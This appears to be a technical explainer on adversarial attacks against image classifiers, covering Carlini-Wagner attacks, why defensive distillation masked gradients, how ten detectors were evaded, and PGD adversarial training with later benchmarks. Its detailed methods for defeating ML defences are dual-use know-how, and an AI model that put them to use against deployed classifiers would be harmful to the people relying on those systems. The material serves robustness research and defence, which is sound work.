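The smaller perturbations also seem to make an image look less like the target class to a person. Papernot and colleagues had started their saliency attack from a completely black image, and the results for some classes, such as 0 and 3, looked like the target digit. Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with all three of their attacks, and none of the resulting images looked like the target digit. The network already classified the black image as a 1, so that target needed no change.

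The L2 and L∞ attacks typically took 10 to 100 times as long as most earlier attacks, and about 10 times as long as repeated FGSM steps. The L0 attack took 2 to 10 times as long as the researchers' own optimised version of a saliency map attack. They gave no exact times because they had written only some of the attacks to run in parallel. No attack took more than a few minutes per image, which is fast enough for an attacker but far too slow for adversarial training.

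### What has replaced it

Most of the extra time goes into the search for c, which repeats the whole optimisation for each new value. Faster attacks avoid these repetitions. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient Based L2 Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced DDN, an attack that doesn't use c. At each step, DDN uses the gradient only to choose the direction of the perturbation. It sets the length separately, making the next perturbation slightly shorter if the current image fools the network and slightly longer if not. The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) also adjusts the size of the perturbation as it runs. ALMA, PDGD and PDPGD keep a weight like c but update it during a single run.

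To compare such attacks fairly, Cinà, Rony and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, all untargeted, in *AttackBench* (2024). They allowed each attack up to 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest perturbations any attack had found, with 100% for a perfect match.

The Carlini-Wagner L∞ attack was among the five worst on CIFAR-10, with a score of 62.5%. FGSM, combined with a search for the smallest successful ε, scored 62.9% and took 8 seconds in total, compared with 2,314 seconds for the Carlini-Wagner attack. The L2 version was in neither the top five nor the bottom five. The limit of 2,000 passes is low for an attack designed for tens of thousands of steps, and the testers had to shorten its search for c to stay within it. The scores therefore measure the attack's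 efficiency, and it might find much smaller changes if it ran for longer.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, went further by combining several attacks for each norm and keeping the smallest change that any of them found for each image. Their seven starting attacks didn't include Carlini-Wagner. They then used a selection procedure to divide a limited number of passes among the attacks. The table shows the selected attacks alongside the leaders in the earlier comparison. APGD is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size, and APGDmin adapts it to look for the smallest change.

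| Norm | Best single attack on CIFAR-10 (Cinà and colleagues) | Combination with 12,000 passes (Scionis and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero (98.4%) | Mainly σ-zero, with PDPGD and FMN |
| L2 | DDN and APGD (both 92.9%) | PDGD, ALMA and APGDmin |
| L∞ | Targeted APGD (97.6%) | APGDmin, PDPGD and FMN |

The targeted version of APGD tries several wrong classes and keeps the best result. DDN was one of the seven attacks available for the combinations, but the procedure gave it no passes. Even a strong attack adds little to a combination if the others already find changes as small as its own on the same images, so this result doesn't show that DDN had become weak.

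Scionis and colleagues tested the combinations on 13 models they hadn't used in the selection. Measured over the whole range of budgets, the L2 combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13 models, and the L∞ combination on 10.

Researchers still use the original L2 attack as an additional test. For example, *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) used it alongside AutoAttack.

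Carlini and Wagner's choice of loss has lasted better than their search procedure. Many newer attacks use the logit margin or a rescaled form called DLR, which divides the margin by another gap between logits so that multiplying all the logits by the same number doesn't change the loss. In Cinà and colleagues' tests on ImageNet, an implementation of APGD that used cross-entropy scored 36.2% in L2 and 39.1% in L∞, while one that used DLR scored 95.9% and 97%. The loss may not explain the whole gap, because the code may have differed in other ways. Cross-entropy is still useful, and the 2026 combinations for L2 and L∞ run APGDmin with both losses because each finds some smaller changes that the other misses.

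## Why did defensive distillation appear to work?

In November 2015, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues introduced defensive distillation in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. Carlini and Wagner later built their attacks to test this defence.

### Soft labels and temperature

Distillation began as a way to compress a large network into a smaller one. The large network, called the teacher, labels each training image with its output probabilities, and the small network learns to reproduce them. These soft labels contain more information than ordinary ones. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give 60% to 7 and 40% to 1, from which the small network can learn that the two digits can look alike.

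A teacher that is nearly certain of every answer passes on little of this extra information. Distillation therefore uses a softmax with an adjustable constant, the temperature T:

- Probability of class i = e^(Zi/T) divided by the sum, over all classes j, of e^(Zj/T)

At T = 1 this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher T brings the probabilities closer together. Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at T = 1, but 0.337, 0.333 and 0.330 at T = 100.

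Defensive distillation uses two networks of the same size:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels at a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Use the teacher, at the same temperature, to produce soft labels for the training images.
3. Train a second network on the soft labels, still at that temperature.
4. Set T back to 1 and use the second network to classify new images.

Papernot and colleagues expected soft labels to make the network less overconfident and better at handling images unlike its training data. They also showed that, for fixed logits, a higher temperature reduces the slope of every output probability with respect to every pixel, so small changes to the image should affect the output less. They assumed that the trained weights would preserve this low sensitivity after the temperature returned to 1, but said that this step needed further formal analysis.

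"Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks" tested defensive distillation with the saliency map attack, which could change up to 112 input values per image. For each of 100 images, the attack tried to make the model predict each of the nine wrong classes.

| Training temperature | Attack success, MNIST | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
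| 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, July 2016) added a test with FGSM on MNIST. At ε = 0.3, the attack's success rate fell from 88% to under 1.5% at a distillation temperature of T = 100.

The 2015 paper argued that the defence "does not start an arms race", because it wasn't clear how an attacker who knew about it could adapt.

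### Gradients that round to zero

The argument about slopes depends on the logits staying fixed, but training at a high temperature changes them. At T = 100 the softmax divides every logit by 100, so the network learns to produce logits about 100 times larger. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner summed the absolute values of each image's logits and found an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for one distilled at T = 100.

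When T returns to 1, the softmax no longer scales down these large logits. If the correct class leads another class by 5 in an ordinary network, the other class has a weight of e^(−5), or about 0.007, relative to the correct one. If distillation widens the gap to 500, the relative weight is e^(−500), or about 10^(−217). The smallest positive number that standard 32-bit arithmetic can store is about 10^(−45), so the computer stores this weight as exactly zero, as it does for any gap above about 104.

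The gradient disappears too. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the input gradient of the cross-entropy loss in a form that makes this easy to see:

- Gradient of the loss = −(1 − py) × (gradient of Zy) + the sum, over the wrong classes i, of pi × (gradient of Zi)

Here py is the probability of the correct class. If the computer stores py as 1 and every pi as 0, both parts are zero, even if the logits depend strongly on the pixels.

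A targeted attack that uses cross-entropy should avoid this problem, because its loss stays steep when the target's probability is tiny. But software using the chain rule calculates that slope by multiplying a huge number, from the logarithm, by a tiny one, from the softmax. If the software has rounded the tiny number to zero, the product no longer gives the correct slope.

The 2015 paper contains signs of this rounding. Papernot and colleagues used 32-bit arithmetic. At T = 100, the average gradient was below 10^(−40) for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 without distillation. They interpreted the small gradients as evidence of a smoother model. Since 10^(−40) is close to the smallest positive value a 32-bit number can represent, many of these gradients were probably exactly zero.

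Dividing all the logits by the same temperature T doesn't change which one is largest. A distilled network therefore predicts the same classes at T = 1 as at T = 100, and has the same adversarial examples. Lowering the temperature only makes them harder to find with gradients of the softmax output.

### Why the earlier attacks failed

L-BFGS and DeepFool failed against defensively distilled networks because the gradients of the softmax output were almost always zero. L-BFGS no longer failed when Carlini and Wagner replaced its loss with one based on the margin between logits, the values fed into the softmax.

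The saliency map attack originally used logits, but Papernot's group used softmax probabilities when attacking distilled networks, so the attack's gradients were also zero. The logit version avoids this problem, but it failed too. Carlini and Wagner explain that it gives changes in all logits equal importance. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 10, the target has 0 and a very unlikely class has −100. Changing two pixels would raise the target's logit by 10 and the unlikely class's by 15. The target would then be level with the correct class, and the unlikely class would still have a probability near zero. But the attack requires the sum of the non-target logits to fall, so it rejects these pixels.

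They argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits larger. That can't be the whole explanation, because multiplying every logit by 100 also multiplies their slopes by 100, which leaves the attack's choice of pixels unchanged. The distilled network's logits presumably also differ from an ordinary network's in their proportions.

FGSM is the least understood case. It initially failed because the gradients were zero, and dividing the logits by T before the softmax should have fixed that. Carlini and Wagner report that distillation still worked against FGSM after this change, and that they couldn't explain why. They cite Papernot and McDaniel's FGSM report for this result, but that report doesn't mention dividing the logits.

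FGSM examples computed on another network could still fool distilled networks. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), another paper led by Papernot, describes FGSM examples computed on an undistilled substitute network that fooled distilled MNIST networks at all three temperatures tested (5, 10 and 100).

### How the defence fell

Carlini and Wagner (2016) were the first to break defensive distillation, in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, with small changes to the existing saliency map attack. They divided the logits by T before the softmax and slightly changed the rule for choosing pixels. On MNIST at T = 100, the attack reached the chosen class in 96.4% of attempts, changing 36 pixels on average. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network and changed 45 pixels. Carlini and Wagner cautioned that this comparison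 wasn't entirely fair, because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

The three attacks that Carlini and Wagner introduced a month later use the logits directly, so the softmax can't block them. All three succeeded every time against networks distilled at T = 100. The table shows the average change for a random target.

| Norm | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
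|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value. On MNIST, the image changes needed to fool the network grew by only 13–25%. On CIFAR-10 they grew by about 80% in L2 and L∞, more than "almost no value" suggests, but the L∞ change was still only 0.023, or about six brightness levels out of 256.

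They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. The saliency map attack succeeded less often as the temperature rose, just as the 2015 paper had reported. For the new L2 attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, or practically none.

Carlini and Wagner also attacked a distilled MNIST network without using its gradients, by making adversarial examples on an undefended network and testing them on the distilled one. The share that transferred rose with κ, the setting that controls how confidently the undefended network misclassifies the examples, and reached 100% at κ = 40. Between two undefended networks, κ = 20 had been enough, so distillation made transfer somewhat harder but didn't prevent it.

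Papernot and McDaniel, two of the defence's inventors, accepted in *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) that attackers could evade it. They attributed the failure to gradient masking and proposed a new version that keeps the temperature T at 1 throughout. The second network learns to put images in an extra "outlier" class when the first network is uncertain about them. They tested the new version only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

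Large logits continued to cause misleading robustness results. Croce and Hein examined a later CIFAR-10 defence whose gradient was zero in nearly every entry, which made projected gradient descent ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant gave a much more accurate measure of the defence's robustness.

### Ten ways to detect an attack

Other researchers tried to detect and reject adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. Carlini and Wagner tested ten such methods from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017). They first used their L2 attack on the classifier alone, as an attacker unaware of the detector would. They then attacked the classifier and detector together. For some methods, they also tested an attacker who knew the type of detector but not its parameters. This attacker had to make adversarial examples against a copy and rely on them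 to fool the original too.

Several detectors use principal components, which are directions in the data ranked by how much the training examples vary along them. The results below are for MNIST unless the table lists another dataset, and the distances are average L2 changes.

| What the detector uses | Attacker unaware of the detector | Attacker who knows the detector |
|---|---|---|
| An extra "adversarial" class in the classifier | 98.5% detected | Evades it; distance rises from 2.05 to 2.26 |
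| A separate network that examines the image | 98% detected | Evades it; distance rises to 2.31 |
| A network that examines the classifier's inner layers (CIFAR-10) | 81% detected, with 28% false alarms | Evades it; distance rises from 0.169 to 0.227 |
| The image's minor principal components | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Evades it by changing only the main components |
| A classifier that sees only the main components | Not reported | Finds it easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
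| Principal components of the inner layers | 62% detected, with 37% false alarms, at the first stage | No special attack needed |
| A statistical test on a whole set of images | Fails on sets of 100 | No special attack needed |
| Similarity to training images in the last hidden layer | Works on MNIST but not CIFAR-10 | Evades it; distance rises to 3.81 |
| Disagreement between random versions of the network | 75% detected; 95% on CIFAR-10 | Evades it 98% of the time; distance rises to 3.68 |
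| Blurring the image before classifying it | 80% no longer misclassified | Evades it with no increase in distance |

Some detectors relied on quirks of the dataset. The pixels at the edge of an MNIST image are almost always black, and ordinary attacks brighten them slightly. This brightening shows up in the minor principal components, but an attacker can avoid it by leaving the edge pixels unchanged. CIFAR-10 images have no such border, and on them the difference between clean and adversarial images in these components disappeared.

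To attack a classifier and a separate detector together, Carlini and Wagner combined them into one function with an extra class. The original classes keep their logits. The extra class gets this score, where ZD is the detector's output, positive for images it flags:

- Score of the extra class = (ZD + 1) × the highest logit of the classifier

Suppose the highest logit is 8. If ZD is 0.5, the extra class scores 12, the highest score, so the combined function rejects the image. If ZD is −0.25, the extra class scores only 6, and the function keeps the classifier's answer. The formula works only when the highest logit is positive. The L2 attack then runs on this function as if it were an ordinary network, and any image classified as the target class has also passed the detector. The researchers chose a nearly linear formula so that a single value of c would work throughout the search.

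For the detector based on similarity to training images, they added a second term to the loss instead:

- Minimise ‖x′ − x‖² + c · (f(x′) + max(−ln D(x′) − m, 0))

D(x′) measures how closely the image x′ resembles training images of the class the network assigns to it, and m is the median of −ln D over the training set. The extra term is zero once x′ looks at least as typical as half of the training images. On CIFAR-10 this term was unnecessary, because 80% of the ordinary adversarial examples already looked more typical than the original photographs.

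The hardest detector to beat ran the network many times with dropout and measured how much its outputs varied. It still caught 60% of the examples made with the combined function, because the uncertainty measure used probabilities instead of logits and no single c worked well. The researchers then fixed several random versions of the network and minimised the sum of their logit losses, so that all of them would output the wrong class. This succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the changes were about five times larger than without the detector, but still imperceptible.

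None of the ten methods withstood an attacker who knew about it. Carlini and Wagner called dropout the only one "not completely broken". Several had looked strong because their inventors tested them on weak attacks. The detector that examines inner layers, for example, caught 99% of FGSM and saliency map examples, but did much worse against the L2 attack, even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it.

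Theory also gives reason to doubt claims that adversarial examples are easy to detect. Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes of size ε can be turned into a classifier robust to changes of size ε/2. Given a possibly altered image, the classifier searches within ε/2 for any image that the detector accepts and returns that image's label. The search can always succeed because the unaltered original is within that distance. Any accepted image it finds is within ε of the original, so a robust detector would have rejected it if its label were wrong.

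The search is far too slow to use in practice, but it gives a way to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the results claimed for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed.

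## What is projected gradient descent, and why did it become the standard attack?

The inventors of defensive distillation had tested it against particular attacks, and a different attack broke it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (June 2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues instead defined all the changes an attacker may make to an input, then trained networks to withstand the most damaging one. They approximated this worst case with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps and brings the input back to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. The paper made PGD the usual way both to attack a network and to train a robust one.

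### Attack and defence as one problem

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues put an attacker inside that average:

- Choose θ to minimise the average, over images x with labels y, of the maximum of L(θ, x + δ, y) over all allowed δ.

The inner maximization in this min-max problem is the budget form of an attack, and the outer minimization is training. An attack is therefore a method for solving the inner problem, and adversarial training is a method for solving both. Training on FGSM examples also fits this scheme, but FGSM maximizes a linear approximation of the loss instead of the loss itself.

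Problems of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939, and two groups applied them to neural networks in 2015, both using single-step attacks. One group, which tested its network only with FGSM, reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. Mądry and colleagues point out that this can't be right, because an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey.

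The formulation defines robustness precisely. If the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, or about 0.69, the correct class has a probability above one half, so the network classifies the image correctly. If the largest loss within the budget is below ln 2 for an image, no allowed perturbation can fool the network on that image. But an attack finds only a high loss, which may not be the largest.

### The algorithm

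For an L∞ budget, PGD works as follows:

1. Add to each value of x a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. If a value is now more than ε from the original, or outside the range from 0 to 1, return it to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.
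6. If there is computing time left, restart from a new random point, and keep the result with the highest loss.

(The name says "descent" because optimisers conventionally minimise, and raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative.)

An L2 budget changes the step and the projection. The step now follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α:

- x′ ← x′ + α · g / ‖g‖, where g is the input gradient at x′.

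If the resulting perturbation δ is longer than ε, the L2 projection multiplies it by ε/‖δ‖. With ε = 1, for example, a perturbation of (1.2, 1.6) has length 2 and shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), keeping its direction. The L∞ projection would change the direction by turning it into (1, 1). Software then clips the pixels to the range from 0 to 1, which can't lengthen the perturbation because the original image already lies in that range. *Decentralized Adversarial Training over Graphs* (2023) describes the L∞ version as FGSM with several steps and the L2 version as the fast gradient method (FGSM without the sign) with several steps.

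Little in this loop was new in 2017, and an older attack had already gone by the same name.

| Attack | What it optimises | Projection after each step | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack (2013) | The classifier's score | Back to the edge of the distance limit | The original input |
| "Projected gradient descent" in Carlini and Wagner's tests (2016) | Distance plus c times a function of the logits | Pixels back to between 0 and 1, with no budget | The image or random points near it |
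| BIM (2016) | The loss | Back to the budget and the valid pixel range | The original image |
| PGD (2017) | The loss | Back to the budget and the valid pixel range | A random point within the budget |

BIM is L∞ PGD without the random start, and Mądry and colleagues call BIM's loop "essentially" projected gradient descent. The evasion attack by Biggio and colleagues is close to L2 PGD if the attacker measures distance in L2 and leaves out the mimicry term. The main remaining difference is that Biggio's attack stops when the score no longer improves, instead of after a set number of steps. Carlini and Wagner's method differs from these attacks because it limits the size of the perturbation only through the distance term in its objective.

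### Why the starting point matters

Suppose an input has two values, both 0, and the attacker may move each by up to 1 in either direction. The attack succeeds if it raises this score above 1:

- s = x1 + x2 − 3·x1·x2

The gradient of s is (1 − 3·x2, 1 − 3·x1), which is (1, 1) at the origin. FGSM therefore moves to (1, 1), where s = 1 + 1 − 3 = −1, lower than at the start.

Small steps from the origin do better but also fail. With steps of 0.25, BIM reaches (0.25, 0.25), where s is 0.3125, and then (0.5, 0.5), where s is 0.25. Both slopes are negative there, so it steps back to (0.25, 0.25) and keeps alternating between the two points. Smaller steps would hardly help, because the two values start equal and always have equal slopes. They therefore stay equal, and s never exceeds 1/3 when they are equal.

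A random start breaks the tie. This is the path from (0.5, −0.2), with the same steps of 0.25:

| Step | x1 | x2 | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0.75 | −0.45 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1 | −0.7 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.95 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

In the third step, the gradient update would move x1 to 1.25, so the projection returns it to 1. The attack succeeds after one step and reaches the highest possible score after four.

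The attack fails from about 12% of starting points drawn uniformly from the allowed square, because both values cross 1/3 in the same step and it gets stuck much as it did from the origin. Restarts help because three independent starts all fail only about 0.2% of the time.

### Many peaks of similar height

The example has two best points, (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which are far apart but have the same score. Mądry and colleagues found something similar in real networks. They took several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, started PGD from 100,000 random points around each, and ran it until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses fell in a narrow range with no outliers. This held for both ordinary and PGD-trained networks, though the losses were much lower for the PGD-trained ones.

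The runs found different perturbations. Their end points were about as far apart as random points within the budget, and the perturbations were nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point.

This was surprising, because a function with so many separate peaks can be very hard to maximise. If nearly all the peaks are equally high, an attacker needs to find only one. The researchers acknowledged that the experiment can't rule out a rare, much higher peak, but none of the 100,000 starts reached one.

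Attacks that reach similar losses can still differ in whether they fool the network. The PGD-trained MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy against a 40-step attack from one random start, and 90.4% when the attack used the best of 20 starts. For about 3% of the images, the attack's success depended on where it started.

### What Danskin's theorem justifies

For each batch of images, PGD training first attacks the images using the network's current weights, then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images with their correct labels. But the worst perturbation changes with the weights, so it isn't obvious that the training step can treat it as fixed.

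Danskin's theorem, a result from the 1960s, says when it may. Write φ(θ) for the highest loss that any allowed perturbation of an image can produce. If a single perturbation δ* attains that maximum, and the loss changes smoothly with the weights, then:

- The gradient of φ at θ = the gradient of L(θ, x + δ*, y) with respect to θ, with δ* held fixed.

The training program can therefore treat the adversarial image as ordinary data.

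Deep networks don't meet these conditions exactly. Rectified linear units have a kink at zero, though Mądry and colleagues argue that training practically never lands on one. More seriously, PGD finds a local peak rather than the true maximum, so *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that a poor solution to the inner problem can give a misleading weight update, and notes that people usually stop the inner search early.

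Mądry and colleagues claimed in a corollary that a small step against the gradient at any worst perturbation lowers the worst-case loss, even if several perturbations are equally bad. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) showed that this is false.

Suppose a network has two weights, and two perturbations of an image produce the same, highest loss. The first loss has gradient (3, 1) with respect to the weights, and the second has gradient (−1, 1). PGD happens to find the first perturbation, and training changes the weights by −0.1 times the first gradient, or (−0.3, −0.1). The first loss falls by 1, but the second rises by 0.2, so the worst-case loss increases. Lowering the second weight alone by 0.1 would have reduced both losses by 0.1.

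The original proof contains a small error. It showed that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, and assumed that it falls in the opposite direction. When several perturbations tie for the worst case, the loss can rise in both directions. Cevher's lecture *Adversarial training should be cast as a non-zero sum game* gave the simplest case, a loss of θ·δ with δ between −1 and 1. The worst-case loss is then the absolute value of θ, which increases in both directions from θ = 0.

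Cevher shows that attacks from different random starts end at clearly different perturbations with similar losses, as in the experiment with 100,000 starts. The similar losses make PGD dependable as an attack, but such ties weaken the theory of training with it. Latorre and colleagues proposed a training direction based on the correct reading of the theorem, and on CIFAR-10 it raised robustness faster early in training. With the usual rectified linear units and batch normalisation, plain PGD training still worked better, and they say that current theory can't explain why.

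Other theoretical results are mixed. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2023) proved that alternating between attack and training may never converge, even for a linear classifier, although the game has a unique and robust equilibrium. Mianjy and Arora (2023) proved that the inner PGD attack converges, but only for two-layer networks and a modified loss. The main argument for PGD training is still that it works in practice. In the 2017 experiments, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

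### How robust were the trained networks?

Mądry and colleagues trained their MNIST network with 40 PGD steps of 0.01 and a budget of 0.3. They trained their CIFAR-10 network with 7 steps of 2 brightness levels and a budget of 8 levels, or 8/255. The table gives both networks' accuracy. "Carlini-Wagner loss" means PGD with a loss on the logit margin, within the same budget, rather than the full search for the smallest change. The transferred attacks come from a separately trained copy of the same network.

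| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 95.6% | 56.1% |
| PGD, as in training | 93.2% | 50.0% |
| Strongest PGD tested | 89.3% | 45.8% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss | 94.0% | 46.8% |
| FGSM, transferred | 96.8% | 67.0% |
| PGD, transferred | 95.7% | 64.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner loss, transferred | 97.0% | 78.7% |

The strongest PGD attack used 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. An ordinary MNIST network of the same design classified only 6.4% of images correctly after a single FGSM step. Later attacks somewhat lowered the accuracy estimates for the adversarially trained networks, but the defence remained effective, unlike defensive distillation.

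The MNIST result is partly due to the dataset. The researchers found that the network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight. Such a filter compares each pixel with a threshold and outputs zero for anything darker. Since MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, a change of 0.3 seldom moves one across a well-placed threshold. No such trick exists for colour photographs, which may be why the CIFAR-10 network did so much worse. Even on MNIST, thresholds alone weren't enough. When the researchers tried building them in by hand, without adversarial training, a simple PGD attack fooled the resulting networks on every test image.

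The thresholds also give a reason to distrust the MNIST network's L2 result. The network kept "quite good accuracy" against L2 perturbations of length 4.5, although the researchers remark that changes of about that size could mislead people too. A filter has a slope of zero below its threshold, so the L2 attack may have lacked gradients to follow.

### Bigger networks and stronger training

Robustness needs a larger network than accuracy alone. An ordinary classifier has to separate points, while a robust one has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each point, which takes a more complicated boundary. When Mądry and colleagues trained very small MNIST networks on PGD examples, the networks gave up and predicted the same digit for every image, though they could learn the task from unaltered images. On CIFAR-10 the researchers compared a standard network with one whose layers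 were ten times as wide:

| Network | Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

With PGD training, the extra width raised accuracy on ordinary images by 8 points but robust accuracy by only 2. In this comparison, at least, the larger size mostly restored accuracy on ordinary images that had been lost to robust training.

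### Is PGD a "universal" attack?

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on input gradients would find much higher losses than PGD does. If so, a network that resists PGD would resist every such "first-order" attack. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against opponents with limited computing power rather than against all opponents. Their evidence was that the final losses fell in a narrow range and that PGD-trained networks also withstood the other attacks they tried.

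One weakness of the conjecture is that it concerns the loss, while an attacker wants a wrong answer. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, criticise the use of cross-entropy as a stand-in for classification errors. Suppose a network has three classes, and one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. The network still answers correctly, with a cross-entropy loss of 0.92. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.50, which makes the answer wrong even though the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first perturbation and fails to cause an error.

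Robey and colleagues instead maximise the logit margin separately for each wrong class and use the class with the largest margin. In Cevher's slides, networks trained this way avoided the loss of robustness that PGD-trained networks often show late in training.

The fast-training benchmark by Pan and Yao allows a more direct check, because it tested every network with both PGD and AutoAttack. Three of AutoAttack's four component attacks use gradients, with other losses and step sizes. These are some of the CIFAR-10 results:

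| Training method | Accuracy under PGD, 50 steps | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.3% | 44.3% |
| PGD, with averaged weights | 54.2% | 50.5% |
| LIET (single-step) | 56.0% | 50.0% |
| SSAT (single-step) | 51.5% | 38.3% |

The conjecture holds up fairly well for networks trained with PGD, where the stronger test lowers accuracy by 2 to 4 points, but for SSAT the drop is 13 points. Accuracy under PGD also places LIET above PGD training with averaged weights, while the stronger test reverses that order. PGD is therefore a good first test, but the conjecture doesn't extend to networks trained in other ways.

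### Why single-step training fails

The networks trained on FGSM examples had 0.0% accuracy under PGD, lower than networks with no defence. They also classified FGSM images more accurately than unaltered ones, which Mądry and colleagues attributed to label leaking. For small perturbation budgets, the researchers found FGSM a reasonable substitute for PGD, because the loss is nearly linear over such short distances and the two attacks produce similar results.

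The two-value example shows how a network can defeat FGSM without becoming robust. FGSM ends at (1, 1), where the score is −1, so training on that point alone corrects nothing, even though the score reaches 3 at (1, −1). Single-step training rewards any change to the weights that makes FGSM land on a harmless point, including changes that only bend the loss surface.

In catastrophic overfitting, this happens suddenly. Pan recorded the collapse by saving the network every 100 batches. Between two successive saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while accuracy on ordinary images rose from 73% to 80%. The agreement between the directions of the training attack and PGD, measured on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated, fell from 0.82 to 0.00. The training attack was still altering images, but the altered images no longer fooled the network. Accuracy under a PGD attack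 with only three steps was 86%, so that attack did not reveal the failure either.

Pan then asked why training doesn't repair the damage. The training program also kept a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout. Moving in a straight line from the average weights to the collapsed ones changed the training loss by at most 7.5% but destroyed 69–77% of the robustness. Because the loss is nearly flat along this line, training has little slope to follow back to the robust weights.

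His remedy is to reset the weights to their running average whenever robustness on a separate set of images drops sharply. Combined with a training loss that keeps the network's outputs on clean and altered images close together, this prevented every collapse and reached 50.45% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching PGD training. Without the resets, half of the runs collapsed. The method doesn't work for plain FGSM training, where the average itself drifts.

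Other remedies change the attack. Besides random starts, *SORA* describes methods that adapt the step size, such as one that sets it for each image by how closely the random noise resembles the gradient. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) argues that the network learns to treat the single-step perturbation as a trigger, as in a backdoor attack. This would fit the label leaking. It is also compatible with Pan's account, which describes how the weights change rather than what the network has learned.

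### What PGD training costs

Training against a 7-step attack needs 7 forward and backward passes before the one that updates the weights, so each batch takes about eight times as much computation as ordinary training. Larger datasets increase the training time further. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, Pan and Yao measured 28,573 seconds for PGD training with averaged weights. LIET took 11,463 seconds and was just as robust, with 19.9% accuracy under AutoAttack compared with 19.8% for PGD training.

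PGD training also makes a network less accurate on ordinary images. The accuracy of the wide CIFAR-10 network of 2017 fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examines how general this loss is by comparing 186 robust models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinary models of the same or a similar design.

| Dataset and budget | Average loss of accuracy, in points | Exact design matches only |
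|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2, 0.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞, 8/255 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, L∞, 8/255 | 17.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L∞, 4/255 | 8.5 | 8.5 |

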